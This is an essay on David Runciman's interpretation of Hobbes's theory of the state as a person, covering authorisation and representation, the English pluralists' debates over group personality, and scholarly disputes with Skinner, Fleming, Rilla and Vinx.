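# David Runciman on Hobbes, the personality of the state and artificial intelligence

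## What Hobbes meant by a person, and why Runciman took up the question

The personality of the state is an old problem in political theory and law. States borrow money, sign treaties and wage war, and their debts and treaties outlast the people who agreed to them. Yet it is hard to identify an individual or a crowd that does these things. David Runciman, a British political theorist who has taught politics at Cambridge, has returned to the problem several times since the 1990s, drawing mainly on Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651.

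Runciman argued that the state is not its government in a 2003 chapter, which Annabelle Lever quotes in her review of the volume *States and Citizens* (2003). A government, he wrote, is "always a collection of named individuals", and none of them could carry the state's debt or the moral weight of its violence. Nor is the state the crowd of its citizens, since many of the taxpayers who will repay a fifty-year bond are not alive when the treasury issues it. Lever finds the argument too quick, because showing that the state is not the government doesn't establish Runciman's conclusion that it "is never to be identified with anyone or anything, in particular". She is right, but even if the state does consist of particular people and associations, as she would like theorists to consider, we still need an explanation of when their actions count as acts of the state, and Hobbes had one.

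In *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, Skinner (1999) asks how the state can make laws and declare war if it is an artifice, or as Hobbes says, "but a word, without substance". Most political philosophers today agree with Hobbes that the state holds sovereign power, and most would also agree that it is an artifice.

### Runciman's route to Hobbes

Runciman started from groups in general. In the *Introduction* (1997) to his first book, he observes that Western thinkers have commonly explained the state by comparing it with other associations. Aristotle described the city as growing out of the family, and later writers compared the state with the Roman or medieval corporation. A theorist's beliefs about groups therefore determine much of what he believes about states.

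The English political pluralists of the early twentieth century treated the state as one association among many. They cared most about the idea that groups might have personalities of their own, but had little interest in Hobbes except as an opponent. Runciman (1997), in *The mask of personality*, complains that they never saw that Hobbes's "theory of the state was a theory of group personality also". The legal historian F. W. Maitland conflated Hobbes's theory with Henry VIII's cruder picture of a king as head of a body politic, and Harold Laski conflated it with Hegel's.

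There was a practical motive too. Runciman (1997), in *The mask of the state*, notes that the state has to appear as a legal person whenever anyone needs to hold it responsible in law, whether for repaying a debt or for punishing a criminal. Runciman (2000), in *Is the State a Corporation?*, admits that his title question tends to sound archaic, and then tries to show that it matters for how people understand the welfare state. These are his writings that bear on the subject:

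- *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), a history of the pluralists that sets out from Hobbes and the German jurist Otto von Gierke and returns to Hobbes in its last part.
- Two articles of 2000: *Is the State a Corporation?*, which is about Maitland, and *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000), a reply to Skinner.
- "The concept of the state: the sovereignty of a fiction" (2003), the chapter that Lever reviewed.
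- *Maitland: State, Trust and Corporation* (2003), an edition of Maitland's later essays, with Magnus Ryan.
- *Representation* (2008), by Brito Vieira and Runciman, a general study of the concept.
- "Hobbes's theory of representation: anti-democratic or proto-democratic?", the opening chapter of *Political Representation* (2009), a collection that Shapiro, Stokes and colleagues edited.
- *The Handover* (2023), a book for general readers in which states and corporations are the "robots" that humans built centuries before AI, an idea with a precedent in Hobbes's image of the state as an automaton.

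Runciman has also devoted a podcast episode, *Hobbes on the State*, to *Leviathan*. Its blurb says the book's ideas of representation and the state have "a strange and puzzling power"; much of the strangeness comes from one short chapter.

### Persons, masks, authors and actors

Chapter 16 of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, sets out the vocabulary on which his theory of the state depends. It comes between the chapters on human nature and the part about the commonwealth, and Runciman (1997), in *Hobbes and the person of the commonwealth*, treats it as the bridge between them. The chapter introduces ownership of words and actions, which Runciman calls "the only form of ownership possible in the state of nature", where people have no government over them, so it is the only kind they can use to build a state.

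Hobbes begins by defining a person as someone "whose words or actions are considered, either as his own, or as representing" those of somebody else, or even those of a thing. When they represent another's, the attribution may hold "truly or by fiction". Being a person therefore depends on how people take what someone says and does, and the definition doesn't mention minds, souls or bodies. Someone is a natural person if people take his words as his own, and a "feigned or artificial person" if they take them as representing the words of another.

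Skinner points out that "he" in Hobbes's sentence on artificial persons could mean either the speaker or the party he speaks for. Hobbes seems to settle this a little later, when he writes of artificial persons whose words are owned by "those whom they represent", which makes the speaker the artificial person. But in *De Homine*, a Latin treatise of 1658, he defined a person as the one to whom people attribute words and actions. His commentators are divided in the same way. Skinner uses "artificial person" for the party represented, including the state, while many others, among whom he lists Runciman in 1997, have used it for the representative.

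Hobbes took his idea of a person from the theatre. He explains that the Latin *persona* meant the outward appearance of a man "counterfeited on the stage", and sometimes just the mask. The word then came to cover anyone who speaks or acts for someone, in court as well as on stage. A person is therefore the same as an actor, and to "personate" is to act or represent oneself or another. Hobbes quotes Cicero, who said that he alone bore three persons: his own, his adversary's and the judge's. Brito Vieira and Runciman trace the line to Cicero's *De Oratore*, where the advocate Antonius prepares for a case by playing all three parts. Cicero also wrote of magistrates who bear the person of the city, so the idea had been applied to politics long before Hobbes. Hobbes's first readers would have understood this usage. Skinner recalls the tradesmen in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who decide that one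 of them must present the person of Moonshine and another must present Wall, though the audience understands that the wall has not authorised anyone to play it.

An attorney and an impostor both play a part, and Hobbes distinguishes them by an analogy with property. Just as goods have an owner, actions have an author. The right to possess a thing is dominion, and the right to do an action is authority. When an artificial person acts with a commission from the one they represent, the representative is the actor, the one who owns the words and deeds is the author, and the actor "acteth by authority". Skinner thinks this may be Hobbes's most original contribution to the theory of the state. Hobbes had already called the city a single civil person in his political works of 1640 and 1642, but he had not explained how anyone's act comes to count as the city's. The language of authors and authorising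 first appears in *Leviathan*.

### An agent, then an overseer

Suppose a merchant commissions an agent to buy a warehouse for no more than £500. The agent is a natural person when he orders his own dinner, but an artificial person and an actor when he signs for the warehouse. The merchant is the author, and the agent's authority is the merchant's right to buy, which the agent exercises under licence. A contract at £450 binds the merchant as if he had signed it himself, but one at £700 does not, because Hobbes holds an author only to what he authorised. A seller who never asked about the limit dealt with the agent "at his own peril". If the agent invented the commission, the contract binds only the agent.

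Hobbes blames whoever authorized an act, but only up to a point. If the merchant orders something contrary to the law of nature (Hobbes's term for the rules that reason prescribes for living in peace), and the agent had already covenanted to obey him, the merchant, not the agent, breaks that law. But if the act is a crime against the civil law, Hobbes makes both author and actor criminals. That passage, from chapter 27, is reprinted in *Authorization* (2013), a handout for a seminar on Hobbes.

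Skinner finds a likely model in Roman law, which could hold the owner of a ship or a shop liable for what his captain or manager did. He also discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's objection that when a master orders a servant to pay a stranger, only the servant acts, on the master's behalf. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master must answer for the payment as if he had made it. That seems enough for debts and treaties, where the dispute is about who is liable, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted the represented party to act in the ordinary sense.

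Hobbes writes that "there are few things that are incapable of being represented by fiction", and gives as examples a church, a hospital and a bridge, represented by a rector, a master and an overseer. When the overseer hires a mason to mend an arch, he is an actor, like the agent, and he represents the bridge. But the bridge did not authorise him, because inanimate things "cannot be authors". His authority to maintain it comes from whoever owns or governs it. The merchant was both the party represented and the author, whereas here the bridge is represented and its owner or governor is the author. Hobbes adds that nobody can personate things of this kind "before there be some state of civil government". The overseer's authority depends on somebody's title to the bridge, and without government there are no such titles.

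A similar rule applies to children and madmen. A guardian's actions on their behalf are authorised by whoever has the right to govern them, and they count as the authors only if they later have the use of reason and judge those actions reasonable. Idols are the extreme case, since the gods of the heathen held possessions and rights through officers whom the state appointed, although "an idol is nothing". Someone can therefore represent a thing and manage its property even if the thing does not exist. Hobbes later said outright in *De Homine* that an inanimate thing can be a person, in the sense that it can own goods and bring lawsuits.

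### How a multitude becomes one person

Unlike a bridge, a crowd is made up of people who can each speak. For Hobbes this is the difficulty, because a multitude is "not one, but many" and has many voices. It becomes one person when one man, or one assembly, represents it with the individual consent of each member. The representative is then the single actor, and every member is an author of everything it does in their name or, if they set limits, of whatever it does within them.

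Hobbes says that "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" makes the person one. A thousand people who all want war are still a thousand people, and if half of them change their minds, whatever unity they had is gone. But if each has authorised the same representative, that representative speaks for them as one even when they quarrel, and those who hate the decision still own it.

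For Hobbes, an assembly can be a representative only if it can produce a single voice, which it does by majority vote. If forty members vote yes and sixty vote no, the forty cancel out forty of the sixty, and the remaining twenty stand uncontradicted. An even split usually leaves the assembly "mute", but when judges divide equally the accused goes free, since "not to condemn is to absolve". Hobbes says a body in which every member has a veto is not a representative.

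Hobbes's argument had a political purpose. Brito Vieira and Runciman describe two opposed views among medieval writers. Some thought a group had to be a person before anyone could represent it, and others thought it became one only through its representatives, whose power came from the emperor or the pope. Hobbes agreed with the second group that representation comes first, but he dropped the emperor and the pope. He was also arguing against the more recent "king-killing" writers of the French wars of religion, who had imagined the people making a covenant with their king as a single party. That would allow the people to complain if the king broke the covenant. But if there is no people until someone represents it, there is no such party to the covenant.

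In chapter 17, the subjects create a state by making a covenant with one another. In the passage *Authorization* reprints, it is as if each man said to every other, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself, to this man", on condition that the other does the same. The multitude "so united in one person" is the commonwealth, or state. The sovereign, who may be a monarch or an assembly, carries that person. An ordinary author can limit a commission, as the merchant did. Brito Vieira and Runciman stress that the subjects cannot, because nobody stands above the sovereign to enforce the limits and because the sovereign needs full power to protect the subjects.

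Hobbes says plainly that the commonwealth is one person, but he does not say which of the kinds illustrated in chapter 16 it is, so Runciman, Skinner and their critics have given rival answers. It resembles the merchant in that the people behind the sovereign can authorise him and own what he does. It resembles the bridge in that it cannot sign anything or appoint anyone until it has a sovereign to act for it. But a bridge can be represented only once there is a civil government, and the commonwealth is supposed to be where civil government starts.

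## Are groups real persons? Gierke, Maitland, Figgis and Runciman's verdict

A company or a church has a government above it that can make it a person in law, but a state does not. This difference would matter less if groups could be persons without a government's help, and the English pluralists thought they could. They started from Maitland, who suggested in his introduction to Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900) that state and corporation belong to one genus. If he was right, we should be able to learn something about the state from what makes a corporation a person.

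### The case for concession

The concession theory holds that a corporation is a person only because the state grants it that standing. J. N. Figgis, a priest and historian, traces the idea in *Churches in the Modern State* (1913) to Sinibaldo Fieschi, the canon lawyer who became Pope Innocent IV. The medieval Church had many cathedral chapters and religious orders that held property, and lawyers needed a way to treat each as a single owner. Innocent called them persons, but only as a legal fiction, which meant that the ruler could give or withhold the name.

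A good argument for this is that when merchants incorporate, they separate the company's property and debts from their own, which affects outsiders who never agreed to it. The merchants can't do this just by contracting with one another. *Who Speaks for the Corporation?* (Mansell, 2025) discusses David Ciepley, a critic of shareholder ownership, who concludes that even a private business owes its corporate standing to government. There is also a political argument, since a state that grants personality can attach conditions to it. Hobbes feared corporations that grew too numerous, and compared them to "wormes in the entrayles of a naturall man".

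A concession theorist does not have to say that corporations are imaginary either, since something can be made and still be real. The jurist Frederick Pollock derived "fiction" from the Latin *fingere* in the sense of making rather than feigning. The philosopher John Dewey reports this in *Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) and adds that calling a corporation "only" the law's creation is like saying that "only" man gives a locomotive its existence.

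The danger is that a government may refuse to grant a group legal personality. Figgis describes how France, under its 1901 law on associations, withheld permission from nearly all religious communities and dissolved them. Émile Combes, the prime minister who applied the law, wrote that there could be "no rights except the right of the State". Someone who holds the concession theory can still think Combes a tyrant, but on that theory the monks could complain only as individuals, because without the grant their community did not exist in law and so could not be wronged.

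### Gierke's fellowship

Gierke spent much of his career on a four-volume history of group life in Germany, *Das deutsche Genossenschaftsrecht*. Kirby (2017), in *History, Law and Freedom*, quotes his definition of a *Genossenschaft*, or fellowship, as a body "based on the free association of its members" and possessing "an independent legal personality". In a passage that Figgis reprints, Gierke asks whether human associations might be real unities, so that the law, in treating them as persons, only recognises what they already are.

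Gierke's best evidence came from the courts. Germany had officially adopted the Roman doctrine that corporations are fictions, but Figgis reports Gierke's finding that German judges kept having to treat societies as real persons. Figgis adds that any lasting society acts with the unity and sense of direction that people attribute to a person. It also changes its members, who come to want things they would not have wanted alone.

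All this shows that groups are more than lists of members. It is weaker evidence that a group has a will of its own, because rules can produce much of the same behaviour. Hobbes's assembly reaches a single decision by counting votes, and we don't have to suppose that it has a mind.

### Maitland on trusts, parsons and the Crown

Scholars dispute how far Maitland followed Gierke, and Runciman's emphasis has shifted. Runciman (1997), in *Trusts and sovereigns*, describes Maitland as "broadly approving" of real group personality. Six years later, in the introduction to Maitland's *State, Trust and Corporation*, Runciman and his co-editor Magnus Ryan present Maitland as a historian who offered no such doctrine and called the philosophy "no affair of mine". The later description fits the essays in that volume better. Kirby, who calls Runciman's 1997 book the standard work, points out that studies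 of pluralism have relied on those essays alone. He finds a firmer defence of realism in Maitland's book on the medieval borough.

English groups had in any case found a way round the question. Suppose three members of a congregation buy land for a chapel, and a deed binds them to hold it for the congregation's worship. In strict law these trustees own the chapel, but a court of equity will make them use it for the congregation. When one trustee dies another takes his place, and the congregation never needs a charter from the state. The Stock Exchange, the Jockey Club and the trade unions all operated this way. Maitland imagined a Frenchman answering the English term for such a group, "unincorporate body", with "inanimate soul!" Writing for German readers, he called the trust "a big affair".

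He had less patience with the corporation sole, a corporation consisting of one person at a time. In *The Corporation Sole* he calls it a "very odd term which seems to approach self-contradiction". Sixteenth-century lawyers devised it for the parish parson, who could live off the church's land but could not sell it. Somebody had to own the land, so they said the parson owned it as a corporation. But a true corporation outlives its members and can make contracts with them, and the parson's could do neither. When he died, ownership of the land was suspended until his successor arrived.

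Edward Coke and the lawyers of his day then put the king in the same class. Maitland (1901), in *The Crown as Corporation*, says the king was "parsonified". This ought to have separated the king's public property from his private property, but it didn't, and George III had to ask Parliament's permission to hold land as an ordinary man. Another difficulty arose after the rebellion of 1715, when Parliament gave the king some traitors' estates to hold for "the Publick". The tenants of one estate had customarily paid a fine whenever their lord died, but the king in his public capacity never died, so in 1738 Parliament had to enact that he did die for the purpose of these fines.

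The national debt was a more serious matter. One king had closed the Exchequer and ruined the goldsmiths who had lent to him, so lenders wanted a better debtor, and statutes began to name the Publick as the debtor. Maitland asks who this Publick is and concludes that lenders rely on an "honest and solvent community" with the king at its head, not on the king himself or the ministers of the day. He therefore sees the Crown as a corporation of very many members, which he would rather call the Commonwealth.

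In a lecture at Newnham College, Cambridge, he went a little further. He said that many groups are "right-and-duty-bearing units" whether or not the state recognises them. Lawyers might call their personality a fiction, but if it is one that "we needs must feign", it will occur to us that it is "somehow or another very like the simple truth". Runciman quotes the remark in his article of 2000. It only hints that groups are real persons, since people may need a fiction to manage their debts and property without that making it true. But it does count against the view that group personality can be ignored because it is a fiction.

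### Figgis and the Free Church of Scotland

Figgis had been Maitland's pupil but was much less cautious. His best example was a Scottish lawsuit. The Free Church of Scotland had broken away from the established Church in 1843, and its majority later united with the United Presbyterians. A small minority, nicknamed the "Wee Frees", objected that the union loosened the Free Church's Calvinist doctrine and abandoned the principle of an established church. In 1904 the House of Lords agreed with the minority and awarded them all of the Free Church's property.

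Under the concession theory, the Free Church was not a person, because the state had never incorporated it. The judges had to consider a fund, its trustees and the purposes for which donors had given the money. If those purposes included strict Calvinism, the fund belonged to those who still held to it, however few. The Lords reasoned in much this way.

On Gierke's theory, the Church itself owned the property and had changed its mind, as a person can. The judges needed to ask only whether its proper authorities had made the change. Maitland's work does not point as directly to a verdict, but it explains how the Church came to be in this position. The trust had let it do without a charter, but had also tied it to the terms on which it first received its money.

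Figgis thought the judges had made themselves theologians by refusing to recognise the Church. R. B. Haldane, arguing for the majority, told them that the Church's identity lay in "the continuity of its life" and not in its doctrine. But he also had to argue about doctrine, and he told Lord James of Hereford that the judge was assuming an anthropomorphic conception of the Supreme Being. Lord James replied that he hadn't had "the slightest idea" he was doing so. The judgment caused riots in several places, and Parliament soon appointed commissioners to divide the property between the two sides.

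That outcome supports Figgis's complaint that the decision was unworkable. It supports his theory less, because the Wee Frees also claimed to be the Free Church, and two bodies can both claim to continue the life of the same church. Figgis chooses between them by asking which changes the Church's "constitutional authority" had approved. A court would still have to read the constitution to find that out. That is easier than interpreting Calvin, so treating the Church as a real person would have helped the judges, but it would not have kept them out of the Church's affairs.

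Figgis wanted the same recognition for every lasting group. He said that the state did not create the family, the Church or the trade union, and that denying their life is like denying a slave's personality. He saw a *communitas communitatum*, a community of communities, rather than a sovereign facing a "sand-heap" of individuals. He believed the medieval state had been one, and that the word "Commons" originally meant this. The state would still register groups, stop them from wronging one another and protect individuals from them.

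That leaves the state with a lot of power, including over when one group has wronged another. Runciman and Ryan call this the perennial dilemma of pluralism: groups need some of the state's standing to be safe from it, but then they start to become its rivals.

Personality also brings liability. In the Taff Vale case of 1901, the House of Lords made a railway union pay for the damage a strike had done, although the union was not a corporation. Figgis took the decision as evidence that judges could not go on ignoring the real life of groups. But, as Kirby notes, the unions had avoided legal personality precisely to protect their funds. Parliament later protected them. Runciman and Ryan take the case to show that a group that wants a life of its own must answer for what its agents do.

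### Why pluralism faded, and what it missed in Hobbes

Three other pluralists took the argument in different directions:

- Ernest Barker translated more of Gierke in 1933, but unlike Maitland he did not approve of real group personality. Runciman treats his introduction as marking the movement's demise.
- G. D. H. Cole was a guild socialist, who wanted self-governing bodies of workers to run industry. He defined associations by their functions, and by the time he had finished, Runciman writes in *Laski and political pluralism* (1997), "there was not much of Gierke left".
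- Harold Laski coined the term "political pluralism" and developed the theory in Montreal and at Harvard between 1914 and 1920. The United States was already a federation, so federal ideas were less distinctive there.

In *The return of the state*, Runciman (1997) finds pluralism's abrupt end its most striking feature. Pluralist ideas dominated English political theory in the 1910s but lost their influence in 1920. Maitland and Figgis were dead, and neither had founded a school of historians to continue their work. Laski might have done so, but he had lost interest and was writing *A Grammar of Politics*.

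This explains why the research stopped better than why readers stopped caring. Runciman and Ryan give a fuller answer in the 2003 introduction, where they argue that most of the pluralists did not share Maitland's interest in how the law worked. The pluralists' doctrine became wishful and "moralised", and many of them abandoned it after the First World War because it could not cope with the new realities of political life.

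Runciman thinks that other pluralists, besides Maitland and Laski, misread Hobbes. He says Figgis grouped Hobbes with the French theorist Jean Bodin, Barker grouped him with the jurist John Austin, and Cole passed over him to attack Rousseau. The pluralists' own writings support this account. Maitland says that for Hobbes, as for Henry VIII, the personality of the corporate body is "absorbed by" that of its monarch. Figgis treats Hobbes's Leviathan and Austin's sovereign as two names for the same unlimited power.

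Runciman considers this a serious mistake, because on his reading Hobbes's commonwealth has a personality distinct from both the sovereign and the subjects. Hobbes described how a group becomes one person through its representative, and he applied the idea to the state itself, which no higher authority could have incorporated. The pluralists, who thought a group had to be either real or merely a creation of the state, could have learned from this account while still rejecting his politics.

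### Is the state a corporation?

Runciman returned to Maitland in his 2000 article, where he asked whether the state is a corporation. By this he means something with an identity of its own, apart from the people who govern it and those who live under it. He distinguishes this from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's question of whether a state is an enterprise with a common purpose or an association of people under common rules. A state might have no common purpose and still be a corporation, and Runciman thinks Hobbes and Spinoza both saw the state this way.

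Maitland suits Runciman because he was "self-professedly not a philosopher" and wanted to show that the question mattered in practice. If the state has no identity of its own, it is hard to say who owns the post offices or whom a civil servant serves. Runciman then applies Maitland's conclusions to the welfare state, at a time when politicians such as Frank Field were rethinking it.

A pension (the example is not Runciman's) raises the same difficulty as the fifty-year bond. The ministers who promise it to a young worker will be gone when it falls due, but if the state is a corporation, it made the promise and still owes the money.

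The state is hard to describe as a trustee for its pensioners. Runciman and Ryan argue that a trust consists of the terms in its deed, and no deed sets out what the state owes to everyone, so a metaphorical trust "is, really, no trust at all". A weaker objection is that the usage has faded. Newspapers in Maitland's day often called the Crown a trustee, but Runciman observes that such language now survives mainly for works of art held for the nation, while a National Health Service "trust" is a body with some freedom from government. Treating the state as a corporation at least identifies the debtor, though it doesn't settle how large the pension should be.

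### Who answers for a corporation in Hobbes?

Hobbes knew corporations at first hand, since he held shares in the Virginia Company from 1622 to 1624. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan* he says that such bodies are "made by authority from the Soveraign Power", whose letters and laws limit what their representatives may do. Rutger Claassen and Sean Fleming therefore read him as a concession theorist. On Claassen's account, as Mansell reports it, the citizens authorise the sovereign, who in turn authorises the corporation. All the citizens then own whatever the corporation does within its mandate. Fleming says that the corporation's act is an act of state.

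Mansell, who teaches business ethics at St Andrews, thinks this confuses permission with authorisation. The sovereign allows merchants to incorporate and sets limits on what the corporation may do, but the merchants "bind themselves up in one Corporation" and choose who will speak for it. Today's shareholders would therefore own the company's acts. Hobbes wrote in the English text that an act within the limits is "the act of every one", which could mean every citizen, but in the Latin edition he added "of those who compose the body".

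Hobbes's rule about debts also supports Mansell. If an assembly of merchants borrows money, Hobbes holds each member who voted for the loan liable, even for the whole debt, and does not hold the public liable. He advises dissenters to protest openly.

But the passage also counts partly against Mansell. Hobbes says that members own the representative's lawful acts because these are the sovereign's acts, of which every subject is an author. That reason applies to all citizens, not just shareholders. Mansell seems right about who chooses the representative and who pays, but Claassen better explains why the sovereign's letters matter so much.

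Mansell also separates owning an act from being guilty of it. His modern example is BP, which had paid an estimated $61.6 billion by 2016 for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The payments reduced shareholders' equity, including that of people who bought shares after the accident, but did not imply that any shareholder was to blame. The example only partly fits Hobbes's account, because Hobbes holds that when a representative exceeds the law or the charter, members who did not agree to the act do not own it.

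Neither account can simply be extended to the state. A company's members have a charter, and a court can hold their representative to it, but Hobbes's subjects have neither a charter nor a court above their sovereign. So if their commonwealth is a person by fiction, as Runciman argues, no legislator can have granted that fiction.

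## Is Hobbes's state a fiction? Runciman, Skinner and their critics

In his first book, Runciman called Hobbes's state a fictitious person, as Gierke and Oakeshott had. Skinner thought all three were wrong. In a lecture from 1998, published in 1999, he put the state in a class that Hobbes had not named, which Skinner called purely artificial persons. Words and actions can be attributed to them, but they cannot appoint anyone to speak or act for them. The class also includes bridges, hospitals and the gods of the heathen.

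Hobbes's definition allows words and actions to be attributed "truly or by fiction". Skinner thought "by fiction" covered only characters on a stage. If an actor playing Agamemnon promises his allies fifty ships, nobody in the audience can demand them. But if a king promises fifty ships in a treaty, he binds his state, and the ally can demand them from his successor. For Skinner, the king's promise is "truly" the state's, so calling the state fictitious wrongly groups it with characters like Agamemnon.

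Hobbes says bridges and hospitals are represented "by fiction", a phrase Skinner has to call misleading. Skinner points out that when Hobbes translated the passage into Latin in 1668, he dropped the words and wrote that few things are incapable of being persons. This revision is decent evidence that Hobbes came to dislike the phrase, but weaker evidence of what he meant by it in 1651.

Runciman's 2000 reply, *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?*, draws the line differently. He reads Hobbes as saying that attribution is true when the party represented has authorised the representative, and fictional when it could not have done so. A merchant's agent represents the merchant truly, but an overseer represents a bridge by fiction. Runciman groups the state with the bridge because neither can act or authorise anyone. This is a literal reading of Hobbes's sentence about bridges, and it doesn't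 make the state unreal in the way Skinner feared. The fictional attribution has real consequences, such as taxes and wars, and Runciman calls the state "a person by fiction, but also a person in the real world".

Brito Vieira's *Making Up and Making Real* describes a medieval precedent for the idea. The philosopher William of Ockham objected that a merely represented person was a fantasy with no existence outside the mind. The jurist Bartolus answered that this was correct if we speak properly about reality, but wrong according to legal fiction, since corporations have rights and duties in law. Hobbes, as Runciman reads him, could say much the same about the state, although its founders have no legal system to rely on, as Bartolus did.

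Skinner eventually adopted Runciman's term. He was using it by 2005, and Brito Vieira notes that he keeps it in *From Humanism to Hobbes* (2018). This required little change in his view, since he had already classed the state with bridges and idols. Runciman had already agreed that the state's acts have real effects, so by then they differed mainly over how widely one phrase applied.

### What the fiction does for Hobbes

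The fiction lets the state outlast any one ruler or generation of subjects. Runciman argues that Hobbes wanted an institution whose identity did not depend on the ruler's and which was "something more than the random congruence of the multitude". Hobbes says in the dedication of *Leviathan* that he speaks "not of the men" but of "the Seat of Power". Skinner takes this distinction seriously, arguing that sovereigns do not own their sovereignty but hold an office whose main duty is the safety of the people.

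Sean Fleming, a political theorist at Cambridge, explains how this continuity might work. In *Reply to Critics*, he argues that a multitude becomes one person by authorising a common representative and remains one as long as the chain of representatives is unbroken. In his view, Poland and Ethiopia continued to exist for years after other powers had annexed all their territory, because they still had representatives who spoke and acted in their names. This extends Hobbes's theory but follows his reasoning. Hobbes thought that a commonwealth without a sovereign was only a word, so its survival depends on whether anyone is still entitled to speak for it.

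Hobbes also used the fiction to answer a political argument of the 1640s. Henry Parker, who wrote for Parliament against Charles I, argued in 1642 that a king is greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together, because his power came from them. Hobbes replied that "the speech is absurd" on either reading of "all together". If it means each of them, Parker contradicts himself, since he admits that the king is greater than each. If it means the people as one person, the sovereign bears that person, so the people's power is the same as his.

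Parker would have rejected the second half, because he believed that a people could act as a body before it had a king, and Hobbes's dilemma assumes that it cannot. The argument therefore depends on Hobbes's theory of persons. If we grant that theory, the king's opponents have few grounds for objecting. They cannot object as a people, because a people can speak only through its sovereign. They also cannot object as individuals, because each has authorised whatever the sovereign does, and a man who complains of it "complaineth of that whereof he himself is author".

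### An actor or a character?

Fleming accepts Runciman's conclusion but thinks he reached it "through a faulty line of reasoning". In *Leviathan on a Leash*, a theory of when states are responsible for what governments do in their names, Fleming borrows Runciman's idea that the sovereign represents the state by fiction. He also borrows Runciman's triangular picture, in which one party (the subjects) authorises a second (the sovereign) to represent a third (the state).

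Hobbes opens chapter 16 of *Leviathan* by defining a person as someone who represents himself or another, and Runciman takes this definition to cover every person. But the sovereign represents the state, which itself represents no one. Runciman therefore maintains both that all persons are representatives and that the state, which is not a representative, is a person.

Fleming's solution is that Hobbes used the word "person" in two senses. It could mean a representative, such as an estate agent, or whoever is represented, such as the agent's client. In *The two faces of personhood*, Fleming argues that the state is a person only in the second sense, as a character played by the sovereign. Most scholars have assumed the first sense, and so have taken Hobbes's state for an early version of what philosophers now call a corporate agent, a group that can form intentions and act on them.

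There is good textual support for a second sense. Brito Vieira points to chapter 42 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that a person, properly speaking, is "that which is represented by another". She doesn't find the double usage surprising, because on Hobbes's theory a thing becomes a person when someone represents it as if it could speak and act. Runciman could accept this and still call the state a person by fiction, though he would have to give up the claim that every person is a representative.

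Fleming also makes the more controversial claim that the state can never disagree with its sovereign, as a client can with her estate agent, because the state has no will apart from the sovereign's. Hobbes says that a commonwealth "hath no will" and makes no laws except by the will of whoever holds sovereign power. He had a motive for saying so, since if the state had a separate will, rebels could claim that the king had misrepresented it.

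In *On Sean Fleming*, Jerónimo Rilla of the University of Buenos Aires agrees that the state is like a fictional character, but thinks this view leaves out the important fact that the character comes with a script. The sovereign holds an office, and there are better and worse ways of filling it. If a sovereign grants a subject a liberty that would undermine sovereignty itself, Hobbes says we should understand that "it was not his will". Rilla concludes that the state has intentions of its own, which a given ruler may fail to carry out, and is therefore a "fictional agent".

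Fleming answers that by this logic bridges must have wills too, since an overseer can look after a bridge well or badly. An actor can play Robin Hood badly without Robin Hood having any view of the performance, because the audience decides whether it is plausible. Fleming also asks whom the state would be playing if it were the actor. It can't be the people, because for Hobbes the people and the state are the same thing.

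Fleming's reading of Hobbes is better than Rilla's. The passage about liberties doesn't help Rilla much, because the "his" in it refers to the sovereign. Hobbes is explaining how to interpret a careless grant by a ruler who presumably wants to keep ruling, and that doesn't require a second will. Rilla is more persuasive about why Hobbes might have wanted a stronger state. Parliament's supporters were claiming to speak for Liberty and the People, and the state had to compete with these personifications for the subjects' loyalty. Fleming replies that authorisation already puts the state above its rivals, because the state is the only fiction whose representative every subject has authorised without limit. This establishes which representative has the right to speak, but people might still follow another.

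### Whom does the sovereign represent?

Lars Vinx, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, rejects altogether the idea that the state is a fiction. He argues that the person of the state is only a set of direct relationships between the sovereign and each subject who authorises him, with no third party involved, like the relationship between a merchant and his agent.

Vinx's main argument comes from Hobbes's remark that nobody can represent things like bridges before there is a civil government, because until then nobody has title to them. But the sovereign has to represent the state from the moment the covenant creates it, before any government could have granted title. So if persons by fiction are persons in the way a bridge is, the state cannot be one of them. Vinx thinks Hobbes comes close here to explicitly disavowing the view that Skinner and Runciman share.

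In his lecture, Skinner had seen part of the difficulty. He needed someone with a right over the state who could authorise its representative, and he found a model in Hobbes's chapter on families. In the state of nature, a mother has dominion over her child because she bore it and can choose whether to nourish it. The multitude likewise brings the state into being, so it has the right to say who will act for it.

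Vinx calls this comparison fanciful and says it has no very direct support in the text. It is also awkward, because a child exists before its mother decides who will bring it up, whereas the multitude has no state until it has a sovereign. Still, the example weakens Vinx's case somewhat. Hobbes says in chapter 16 that before civil government "there is no dominion of persons", but in chapter 20 he gives mothers dominion over their children before civil government. If he was this careless about dominion in the state of nature, one sentence about bridges cannot settle what he thought about the state.

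Brito Vieira has a better reply. She agrees that the commonwealth cannot be a person in civil law, since it makes civil law possible. But she thinks it can still be a person by fiction, because people can represent themselves by nature, before there are any courts, and the law of nature already requires them to seek peace and keep their covenants. A state therefore needs only people who can bind themselves to one another, not an owner with a legal title, as a bridge does.

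Vinx could answer, as he does to a similar suggestion, that Hobbes never mentions a special kind of fictional person exempt from the rule about bridges. That is true, but Hobbes also never says in *Leviathan* what kind of person the state is, so his silence doesn't favour either side. Vinx's argument shows that the bridge is a poor model for where the sovereign's authority comes from. It doesn't show that the state can authorise anyone, and Runciman classed the state with the bridge because neither can.

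Vinx's second argument is that the right the sovereign exercises must still belong to the subjects, because Hobbes says that someone who acts by authority has a licence from "him whose right it is". Skinner has the subjects transferring the right and remaining responsible for its use, which Vinx thinks is a confusion. If you sell a horse, you are not answerable for where the buyer rides it, though you may be if you send a servant out on a horse you still own. Whose right it is matters politically, because a sovereign who exercises the subjects' own right cannot do in their name what they could not reasonably do themselves. If he punishes people at random, for example, they need not accept the act as their own.

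This is attractive, but Hobbes's covenant has each man say that he will "authorise and give up" his right of governing himself, which sounds like both licensing and selling. If this is a confusion, it seems to be Hobbes's own. Vinx's account also has more trouble explaining long-term debts. If the state consists of relationships between a sovereign and his present subjects, the people who repay a bond in fifty years must have taken on the debt by authorising the sovereign in their turn. That may be workable, but it is less direct than saying that the state owes the money.

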